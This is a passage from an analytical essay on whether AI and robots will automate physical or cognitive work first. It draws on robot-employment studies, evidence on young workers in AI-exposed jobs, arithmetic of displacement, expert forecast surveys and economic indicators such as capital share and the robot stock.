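| *Robots and Jobs* | American local labour markets, 1990–2007 | Falls by 0.2% of the population for each extra robot per 1,000 workers | Wages fall by 0.42% |
| Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* | German counties, 1994–2014 | No overall change | Average earnings of exposed workers hardly change |
| Graetz and Michaels (2018) | Industries in different countries | No overall change | Productivity rises |

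The American estimate implies that each robot replaced about 3.3 workers nationally, according to Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?*. This follows if 60% of people have jobs, because 1,000 workers then belong to a population of about 1,667, and 0.2% of that is 3.3. MIT Sloan puts the total at about 400,000 lost jobs, or only about 0.25% of American employment.

German factories lost jobs too. In an earlier presentation, *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), Dauth and his co-authors estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs. But service companies, especially those that work for other businesses, created enough jobs to make up for the loss. Graetz and Michaels's similar result could hide the same pattern, because a steady total does not show how many people had to change jobs.

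Institutions may explain some of the difference between the two countries. In Germany, robots displaced more workers where unions were weaker, and strict rules on dismissal gave companies a reason to retrain people. Robots made existing factory workers more likely to stay at the same plant, often in better-paid jobs, but those who had to leave lost significant earnings. Young people made most of the adjustment, by starting in services instead of manufacturing or going to university instead of taking vocational training.

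In both countries, comparisons between places also miss any effect that reached everywhere equally, such as cheaper cars, because they show only whether areas with many robots did worse than areas with few. For the same reason, they would miss part of the damage if AI replaced drivers in every town at once.

### Robots and votes

Frey told Aviva Investors that people who lose manufacturing jobs to automation or foreign competition are more likely to vote for populist policies. In the United States, robots and Chinese imports have affected the same areas, and those areas were more likely to vote for Donald Trump. In Sweden, the far-right Sweden Democrats did better among voters whose jobs were at risk of automation.

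The American pattern cannot show how much of the shift robots caused, because imports also hurt the same places. The Swedish pattern comes from data on individual voters, which partly avoids this problem, but people in easily automated jobs also differ from other voters in education, income and where they live.

If robots did contribute to an electoral shift, they did so while eliminating a very small share of the country's jobs. This is plausible because the losses were concentrated in particular places. When a factory closes, local shops and restaurants lose customers too, and new jobs often appear in cities where the former factory workers cannot afford to live. If automation spreads through physical industries first, an electoral shift could therefore come early, long before national unemployment is high.

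### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs concerns young office workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how much of their work language models could do or help with, and divided them into five groups.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was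 15% in July 2025.

Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, much as German manufacturers did when they bought robots. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people mainly delegated tasks to Anthropic's Claude models. Employment was level or rising where people mainly used the models to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI can replace the knowledge recent graduates have from textbooks and written procedures more easily than the practical knowledge of experienced workers.

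They do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. When they compared the most and least exposed groups of occupations, the result depended on which other differences they took into account:

| Adjustment | Employment gap for ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
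| All three together | 8 points |

The last two estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero at the usual 5% level. It isn't clear whether the adjustment for education is appropriate. If demand for graduates fell for reasons other than AI, estimates that leave out education would wrongly include the effect of that fall. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, adjusting for education would remove part of AI's real effect.

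The gap was also larger in the payroll records than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations had followed different trends during the pandemic. A summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates that account for overall hiring at each company have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

### Is remote work to blame?

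Economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap instead, according to Fortune (2026). This explanation now looks weak, because the gap kept growing long after rates peaked and adjusting for rates barely changes its size.

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. The rankings of jobs by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

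When Lambert and Schindler considered AI exposure and remote work separately, each was associated with a junior share of new hires about five percentage points lower by 2025 in highly exposed jobs. When they considered both together, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that companies and regions that had actually offered more remote work later hired relatively fewer juniors.

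Their explanation is that companies hire beginners partly as an investment. Remote work slows beginners' learning and makes them harder for senior staff to supervise, so an experienced person becomes a better choice even if no machine can do the beginner's job.

The timing favours this explanation. When ChatGPT appeared, the junior share of new hires had already fallen by about five points since 2019 in all four countries, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) reports that another study, by the economist Joshua Mask, found lower earnings for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

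Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work and still found a gap of 15 points. Brynjolfsson's team tracked the number of young people employed in the United States up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler tracked the mix of new hires in four countries up to 2025. Because remote work and AI exposure overlap so much, both results depend heavily on the few occupations that rank high on one and low on the other. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found that young workers in exposed jobs have fared worse in the United States and Britain. But a Danish study that asked people whether they used AI found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

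Whatever the cause, the jobs in question are mainly cognitive. Software developers, technical writers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians, cleaners and construction labourers are near the bottom. This is partly because the AI ranking is based on what language models can do, so it would not reflect robots replacing bricklayers. But employment in the less exposed occupations grew by 10%, which would be unlikely if robots were already keeping many young people out of manual work. So far, any disruption from AI has begun in offices, contrary to the physical-first order.

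### Would displaced drivers find other work?

Lasting unemployment is the hardest kind of upheaval to explain without AGI. In *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, argues that if AI replaced all of America's lorry drivers, more than 3 million people would lose their jobs but eventually find others. After centuries of automation, unemployment was about the same when he wrote as it had been 50 years earlier.

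The former drivers would be permanently out of work only if machines outperformed them at essentially every job. Karnofsky lists some jobs that would be hard to automate, including caring for people, intricate manual work, interviewing neighbours and producing training data for AI. These jobs might pay well, because automation elsewhere would make society richer.

He also thinks that AI may be able to do everything a scientist does before it can do every other job a lorry driver could switch to, because science may require less dexterity and social skill. In that case, lasting unemployment among manual workers would come after AGI as defined by remote work.

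Karnofsky argues convincingly about permanent unemployment but says little about the years before people find new work. He treats temporary displacement as no different from the ordinary loss and creation of jobs. But the German workers who had to leave their plants struggled to regain their earnings, and the Swing rioters revolted before the labour market had adjusted.

A collapse in wages, as in some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, could also cause upheaval without high unemployment. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* explains that employers may keep hiring people even when AI is better at everything, if AI is scarce enough to be worth using elsewhere. But those jobs might pay extremely little, and working with people could still cost more than their work is worth. People do not employ chimpanzees, for example, because training and communicating with them would cost more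 than the value of what they produced.

### How fast would displacement have to be?

A simple formula shows how the pace of automation affects unemployment:

Extra unemployment = (share of the workforce displaced each year) × (average years out of work)

The American workforce numbers about 170 million. If all 3 million lorry drivers lost their jobs evenly over ten years and each took six months to find another, 150,000 of them would be out of work at any time, adding less than 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Even if all 3 million were unemployed at once, the rate would rise by only 1.8 points.

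Physical industries together employ roughly 30 million Americans. The next table shows what would happen if machines took over all of those jobs at a steady pace.

| Time to automate physical industries | Jobs lost each year | Extra unemployment if people need six months to find work | Extra unemployment if they need two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.5 million | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
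| 10 years | 3 million | 0.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 years | 6 million | 1.8 points | 7.1 points |

The estimates for slow automation are probably too high. If people work for about 40 years, around 2.5% of an industry's workers retire each year. Over 20 years, employers could eliminate about half of the jobs just by not replacing retirees. Young people would then bear much of the burden, as they did in Germany, because they would have to look for work elsewhere.

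Fast automation is more dangerous than the table suggests, because people would take longer to find work as unemployment grew. Suppose, for illustration, that the rest of the economy could take on 3 million displaced workers a year. If employers eliminated 3 million jobs a year, unemployment would level off. If they eliminated 5 million a year, the number of displaced workers without jobs would grow by 2 million every year and reach 10 million, or about 6% of the workforce, after five years. Nobody knows how many displaced workers a future economy full of AI could take on each year.

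If American employers eliminated all 400,000 of the jobs attributed to robots between 1990 and 2007, they cut an average of about 24,000 a year, less than a hundredth of the displacement that the hypothetical economy could absorb.

This calculation points to a tension in the physical-first account, because the sequence it describes is the one least likely to cause lasting mass unemployment. When machines take over one sector at a time, the remaining sectors can hire the people who lose their jobs. Lasting mass unemployment is much more likely if offices, warehouses and lorries are automated within the same few years. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. Unemployment would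 rise by five percentage points if employers displaced about 17 million Americans a year and each needed six months to find work, or about 4 million a year and each needed two years. Payroll records up to June 2026 show nothing close to either pace, although Amodei's window runs until 2030.

### Ordinary disruption, then something different

Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that people who expect ordinary disruption and people who expect mass displacement may both be right, because one outcome is likely to follow the other.

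In Leicht's first phase, AI takes over particular tasks, as earlier machines did. Some people lose their jobs, but total employment holds up for three reasons. When AI makes something cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that the industry needs more people. Workers move into services that machines cannot provide, where wages rise as the rest of the economy becomes more productive. Building and managing AI also creates new jobs.

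The second phase begins when AI is autonomous enough to run an industry without people, and general enough to do this in so many industries that displaced workers can't find work elsewhere. A software company, for example, could then run without programmers or managers. Leicht guesses that this phase might begin about five years after the first, because some skills are hard to train, AI has difficulty with the physical world, and political opposition will slow its spread.

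The second threshold is close to AGI, so on this account lasting mass unemployment arrives with AGI or after it. Political upheaval could come sooner. Leicht expects even fairly shallow disruption to help populists, and he thinks the alliances that form in the first phase will shape what governments can do in the second. He therefore recommends ordinary measures such as wage insurance and help finding new work, even to people who expect those measures to fail eventually.

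The five-year gap is a guess, and the phases would overlap if AI improved quickly enough. But if Leicht is right about the sequence, employment will look healthy for several years and warnings of mass displacement will seem mistaken. Governments might then abandon plans for a different way of distributing income shortly before they needed them. Leicht proposes that statistical agencies collect more detailed data on automation, and that AI companies disclose how much customers use their models to replace work rather than assist with it.

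## What surveys and forecasting platforms say about the order

The large surveys of AI forecasts include questions about when separate milestones will occur, but not about whether machines will take over physical industries before AGI arrives. Readers can only infer an order by comparing the answers.

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has conducted since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the newest edition, which was published in September 2026 but uses answers collected in December 2024. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for that edition and heard back from about 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. Staff of the leading AI companies are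 probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

### The order researchers expected in 2016

The 2016 edition, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), is old enough to check its forecasts against what has happened since. Researchers estimated when AI would be able to perform 32 tasks and several whole occupations. The table gives the year by which they thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being feasible.

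| Milestone | Kind of work | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Physical | 2022 | Robots fold well but usually much more slowly |
| Write simple programs in Python | Cognitive | 2024 | Reached |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | Physical | 2024 | Apparently not reached |
| Write a good high-school essay | Cognitive | 2026 | Reached early |
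| Drive a lorry | Physical | 2027 | A few driverless lorries on approved routes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | Cognitive | 2050 | Reached |
| Work as a surgeon | Physical | 2053 | Not reached |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top journals | Cognitive | 2059 | Not clearly reached, but far ahead of schedule |

Researchers expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before a computer could match the best mathematics students. Among the occupations, they put AI researcher last, decades after surgeon. Their order is close to physical-first, but simple programming and essay writing also came early. It most resembles Frey and Osborne's forecast, in which routine physical and mental work is automated first and science late.

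Only a few dozen people gave a date for each task, so a difference of two or three years between tasks means little, but the difference between laundry and mathematical research is much too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

By 2023, researchers expected AI to do some fairly demanding computer work soon. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that they gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. They gave the same odds that it could fine-tune a language model without help, which is a small piece of AI research.

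### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts also asks about two much larger milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour means the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that reach the first milestone should also reach the second. Yet in every edition of the survey, respondents have predicted that full automation will come much later than HLMI.

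| Edition | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The later date comes from a question about when occupations will become automatable, and both questions tell respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues therefore misread the question when they attribute the later date to a requirement that machines be deployed. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts is unsure why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. One plausible explanation is that respondents consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, before they give a date for all labour, and that thinking about these jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

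HLMI covers physical tasks too, as the blogger Zvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey*. The 56 years between the survey's dates of 2042 and 2098 therefore do not measure a delay between cognitive and physical automation, and they do not support the cognitive-first account. This gap is also longer than the 37 years between laundry and mathematical research in the 2016 list, so a change of wording can shift forecast dates more than a large difference in the work itself. Comparing tasks on a single list is safer than comparing answers to two differently worded questions.

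Headlines usually give only the earlier date and leave out the later one, for full automation. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledged that this omission biased its own headline figure.

### How a few answers become a date

Each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 20 years, rather than a complete forecast. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement.

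Forecast dates a century away are particularly sensitive to small changes in near-term estimates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. A constant chance of about 0.75% a year would produce nearly the same two dates. If respondents had instead put the 10% date four years earlier, in 2033, a constant annual chance would have put the 50% date at about 2089, roughly 27 years earlier.

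Estimates also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asks some people how likely a milestone is by a given year, and asks others for the year by which the milestone has a given probability of being reached. According to Sarma and colleagues, such framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

Near-term and long-term forecasts can move in opposite directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers moved their forecasts for several near-term milestones earlier. But a small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their forecast for HLMI from 2062 to 2076. That delay may have been due to chance, since the group was too small for a statistically significant result.

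For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of all paid human tasks machines could feasibly do, instead of asking about a single threshold. The median answer was 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents expected 90% to be feasible in 25 years and 99% in 50, so the last nine percentage points would take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%. These forecasts support the idea of a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate, but they don't show whether those tasks are more like plumbing or scientific research. The forecast of 40% by 2023 is also hard to check because there is no agreed list of tasks to count.

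### Forecasts of AGI that leave out physical work

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrived by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

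These dates cannot show whether AGI comes before or after robots, because robots play no part in the definition. In the AI Impacts survey, AI researchers expected HLMI eight years before the panel's experts expected AGI, even though HLMI also requires machines to do all physical work. The real difference is larger, because the panel's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. The panel gave that an 80% chance, so its overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. The choice of respondents evidently affects the forecasts more than whether the definition includes physical work.

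In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected driverless cars to provide about 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12%. Experts also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, against the public's 10%, Portfolio reports. Ride-hailing is a small part of driving, and AI can assist with an hour of work without taking it over, so neither forecast implies that machines will have largely automated a whole sector by 2030.

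Panel questions can also be hard to interpret. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an early report. It had asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge events, but presented their answers as the probabilities of the events themselves.

In another of the institute's surveys, economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days. Even in that scenario, they expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall only from about 61.9% to 59.3%, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. They evidently think AI could transform research before it causes mass unemployment.

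Many members of the public also expect exceptional cognitive ability to come before the automation of ordinary jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out at Anthropic, surveyed American adults and Anthropic staff. It found that 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work. Among Anthropic staff, the figures were 91% and over half. Part of the difference between the two groups' expectations for their own jobs is probably because most people at an AI company work on computers. People may also know the difficulties of their own job better than those of Nobel-level research.

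Under a loose enough definition, AGI has already come first. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 22.3% said that AGI existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll counted a system as AGI if it could do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. The sample is small, but the result shows that researchers disagree even about whether AGI is still to come.

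### Metaculus and the model car

Two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, look suited to measuring the delay between cognitive and physical ability. In late July 2026, the median dates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

The weaker question requires a single system to pass a conversation test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. Only the stronger question requires a robot, because the system must be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when connected to suitable hardware. It must also pass a harder conversation test, answer questions in many academic subjects and solve programming problems.

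The gap of about four years therefore reflects the robot task and other differences. The later date is mainly a forecast about robots if forecasters expect the model car to be the last condition met, but not if they worry more about the two-hour conversation test. The earlier date may also be late for a trivial reason, since a company could have a capable system and never test it on the video game.

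The forecasts suggest that robots will not take very long to acquire some general dexterity. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts have shortened from about 50 years to about five, even for questions with robotics requirements. One such requirement is assembling a model car, but doing this once in a laboratory would not show that a robot was fast or reliable enough for a factory.

### Which milestones came early or late

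In 2016, researchers expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years, a period that has now ended. Only two of the 20, folding laundry and assembling LEGO, required a robot, and neither has clearly been achieved in full. AI has achieved most of the other 18, which included transcribing speech, playing poker and answering factual questions.

The forecasts were most wrong about advanced cognitive work, which arrived much earlier than expected. Researchers' forecast for the Putnam contest was about 25 years too late. The automation of AI research, which they had expected to come last among the occupations, is also far ahead of their forecast. According to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take experts seconds. They still fail some debugging tasks that experienced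 researchers can solve.

Much shorter-term forecasts have erred in the same direction. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that, before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the median respondent forecast an end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, below the 24% that o3 had already scored.

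Forecasts for driverless cars have mostly been too early. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, three years after his deadline. Lyft's president predicted in 2016 that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came close. These men had cars or rides to sell, so their errors are weaker evidence than the survey about how accurate forecasts of physical automation are in general.

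Some forecasts have been wrong in the opposite directions. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers would struggle with, and Google announced its driverless cars six years later. Robots also managed Holson's household tasks much sooner than he expected.

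Part of the pattern may come from the choice of milestones. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* distinguishes artificial problems, such as chess and the bar exam, from real work such as driving. An exam supplies all the necessary information and has clear answers, so AI can pass it without being able to do the job. Most of the cognitive milestones that AI reached early were artificial problems. A more realistic milestone was handling a bank's phone calls as well as human operators do, without annoying customers more. It was forecast for 2024, but banks still employ many people to answer the phone.

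Correcting the 2016 forecasts for their errors would move the dates for robots later and those for mathematics and AI research earlier, changing a mostly physical-first order into a cognitive-first one. Applying the same correction to new forecasts would be risky, because today's forecasters know about the earlier mistakes and may already have allowed for them.

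## Indicators for dating the stages

The most familiar indicators of which stage the world has reached respond late. National output changes only after companies have bought machines, installed them and reorganised their work. Results from tests of robots and AI systems can change years earlier, but they don't show whether anyone is using the machines.

### Output and productivity

Economists usually measure output by real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces after adjusting for inflation. If GDP grows at an annual rate *g*, its doubling time in years is:

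T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Christiano's definition of a slow take-off depends on economic output. American statisticians publish a first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends and may revise it for years.

GDP can rise because companies are preparing for automation, before machines have replaced any workers. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI it runs never does useful work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025.

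Productivity is a better sign that machines are doing more. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) also allows for growth in machines and buildings:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share × growth in hours)

If output and capital both grow by 3%, hours grow by 1% and capital receives 40% of income, TFP growth is 3 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.2%.

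A single year of productivity data can support opposite conclusions. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the claim that productivity growth doubled in 2025. The Economist puts that year's labour productivity growth at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. Both could be right, since growth that doubles after a weak year may only be returning to normal. Total factor productivity rose by 0.8% in 2025, according to Wichita Liberty's *America’s Economic Engine Is Still Running*, but that figure is provisional because statisticians divided capital into only six categories instead of the usual 90.

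Early acceleration is also hard to distinguish from steady growth, a problem that *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines mathematically. It cites a 1960 study in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed instead. On such a curve, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left until it reaches infinity. The rate is 2% with 50 years left and 2.5% with 40 years left, a difference that ordinary booms and recessions would easily hide.

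### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for a wider set of warning signs that information technology and AI were about to push the economy across a boundary beyond which growth would rise rapidly. He placed the boundary at growth of 20% a year, which doubles output in 3.8 years. The results below use American data up to the mid-2010s.

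| Test | Result | Time until 20% growth if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1)? | Ambiguous | – |
| Is productivity growth accelerating? | No | – |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes | About 100 years |
| Is capital growing faster and faster relative to output? | No | – |
| Is information capital, such as computers and software, a rising share of all capital? | Yes | More than 100 years |
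| Are official statistics missing rapid productivity growth? | No | – |

For the last test, Nordhaus found no unusually rapid productivity growth in industries that used computers. He reasoned that these industries would have had such growth if computers were improving much faster than the statistics showed.

Nordhaus's estimate of a century comes from extending a linear trend. Capital's share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and in his simulation growth passed 20% once the share reached 80%. At that pace, the share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus called such projections primitive. They also leave out the acceleration he was looking for, so they are better evidence that no take-off had begun than that none would begin this century.

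A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity*, a forum discussion of the tests, accepted them as evidence against an early singularity but doubted Nordhaus's assumption that physical capital would keep growing slowly. That assumption matters here because an industrial explosion would make physical capital grow rapidly.

### Stanford's update

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates this approach every month with 12 US indicators. It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It drops his tests of substitution and unmeasured productivity because nobody maintains timely estimates of either.

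The lab also drops Nordhaus's indicator of a rising ratio of capital to output, because a take-off could eventually push the ratio down. If output is proportional to capital and the economy reinvests all its output, the annual growth rate is at most output divided by capital. An economy whose capital is worth three years of output can therefore grow by no more than 33% a year, and doubling within a year requires capital worth a year's output or less.

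In July 2026 the lab rated six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. It saw "no decisive evidence" overall. Growth in output, productivity and total energy use was close to normal. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research.

The lab fits a trend to each indicator up to 2019 and simulates how the indicator might have varied if that trend had stopped in 2010. It counts a value above 95% of the simulations as strong evidence, and one between 80% and 95% as mild. A series that has kept rising since 2010 can therefore be rated strong without having accelerated recently, as capital's share has been. If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would produce about 0.6 strong ratings and 1.8 mild ones among 12 indicators. The actual totals are higher, but several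 of the indicators overlap.

Ratings can also change quickly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates as neutral in an earlier edition and as mild evidence in the July edition. Interest rates should rise before a boom if people expect to be much richer and see less reason to save. They can be tracked daily through bond prices, but government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can also raise them.

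### Capital's share of income

Capital's share is the fraction of national income that goes to owners as profits, interest and rent instead of to workers. It would approach 100% if machines took over nearly all production, so a share near that level would indicate a late stage. Quarterly figures appear a month or two after those for GDP. The share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as weaker competition that lets companies charge more.

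The lab's network-adjusted capital share is more useful for detecting an industrial explosion, because it follows the money through the whole supply chain:

Adjusted share = direct capital share + Σ (spending on each input per dollar × that input's adjusted share)

Suppose a robot sells for $100,000. The manufacturer pays $25,000 in wages, keeps $25,000 for its owners and spends $50,000 on parts. If 60% of the parts' price eventually goes to capital, the robot's adjusted capital share is 25% + 30% = 55%. A share of 100% would mean that machines made the robot, its parts and their materials without paid human work. The share is flat or falling slightly in American electronics, and the highest share in any sector is below its peak earlier this century. High profits can also inflate this measure, and the supply-chain data it needs often appear a year or more late.

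### Work that machines have taken over

The most direct indicator would be the share of all work that machines do:

Automated share = Σ (weight of each task × fraction of it that machines do)

The weights can be working hours or the wages paid for each task. They should come from a fixed year, as in Davidson's measure of take-off, because automated work becomes cheaper, which can shrink its share of current spending. If machines take over tasks that account for half of all labour costs and cut the cost of doing them by 90%, the automated share of work is 50% by the original weights but only 5/(5 + 50), or 9%, by current spending.

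No statistical agency publishes this share. Surveys measure whether people use AI, but not whether it replaces their work or helps with it. A fixed list of tasks, like the one in *GATE*, also goes out of date as people take on new ones, such as supervising robots.

For a single sector, the number of workers per unit of output is easier to measure:

Labour required = employment / real output

If a sector's output rises by 50% while its employment falls by 25%, it employs half as many workers per unit of output as before. Rich countries publish employment figures monthly, and sector output figures usually follow within a quarter or two. The ratio of workers to output can fall without automation if a factory imports more of its parts or hires an outside company to do its maintenance.

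### How GDP can hide a finished stage

A sector that is almost fully automated can shrink as a share of GDP because its prices fall. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900. It now employs less than 2% and contributes about 1% of GDP, although it produces far more food.

Suppose factories account for $40 of every $100 of GDP. Robots then multiply factory output by five and cut its price by 95%, while output in the rest of the economy doubles at unchanged prices. Factory output is now worth 40 × 5 × 0.05 = $10, and everything else is worth $120. Factories' share of GDP has fallen from 40% to under 8%, even though they are the most automated part of the economy.

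Measured growth also depends on which prices statisticians use. Total output has risen 3.2 times at the old prices, from $100 to $320, but only 2.1 times at the new prices, from $62 to $130. Statisticians update prices regularly, so official growth figures would fall in between. Those figures might show a boom, but not that the factories no longer needed people.

### The robot stock

The International Federation of Robotics estimates how many industrial robots are in use. A doubling time of *T* years corresponds to annual growth of:

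g = 2^(1/T) − 1

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the latest doubling of the robot stock took six years, which means it grew by about 12% a year. Doubling in three years requires 26% growth, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

The robot stock has been moving away from that threshold. At the latest growth rate of 9%, it would take eight years to double. DCNews reports a total of about 5.08 million robots and 603,000 installations in 2025. Doubling the stock within a year would take more than eight times as many installations. The federation forecasts that installations will rise to 806,000 by 2029. Even then, the stock would be growing by only about 8% a year, assuming that robots retire at the rate these figures imply.

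The federation published its 2025 totals in late September 2026, almost nine months after the year ended. That delay hardly matters at 9% growth, but if the stock were doubling every year, by publication there would already be about 1.7 times as many robots as the published total.

The count gives equal weight to a small arm that moves boxes and a large one that welds car bodies. It also excludes driverless vehicles and service robots. A short doubling time can reflect a small starting number, as with humanoids. A doubling time that keeps shortening as the numbers grow would be much better evidence of an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

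### Electricity and machine tools

An industrial explosion would need far more electricity. In Binder's models of the transition from today's economy, utilities take 2.4 to 4.3 years to double their output for the first time, growing roughly 17% to 33% a year. American figures for electricity generation appear within about two months. Stanford's tracker shows generation growing slightly faster than before and lists this as mild evidence.

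Data centres and aluminium smelters can both use a lot of power, so total electricity demand cannot show whether cognitive or physical automation is expanding. Electricity sales to industrial customers are more informative because American statistics count most data centres as commercial customers.

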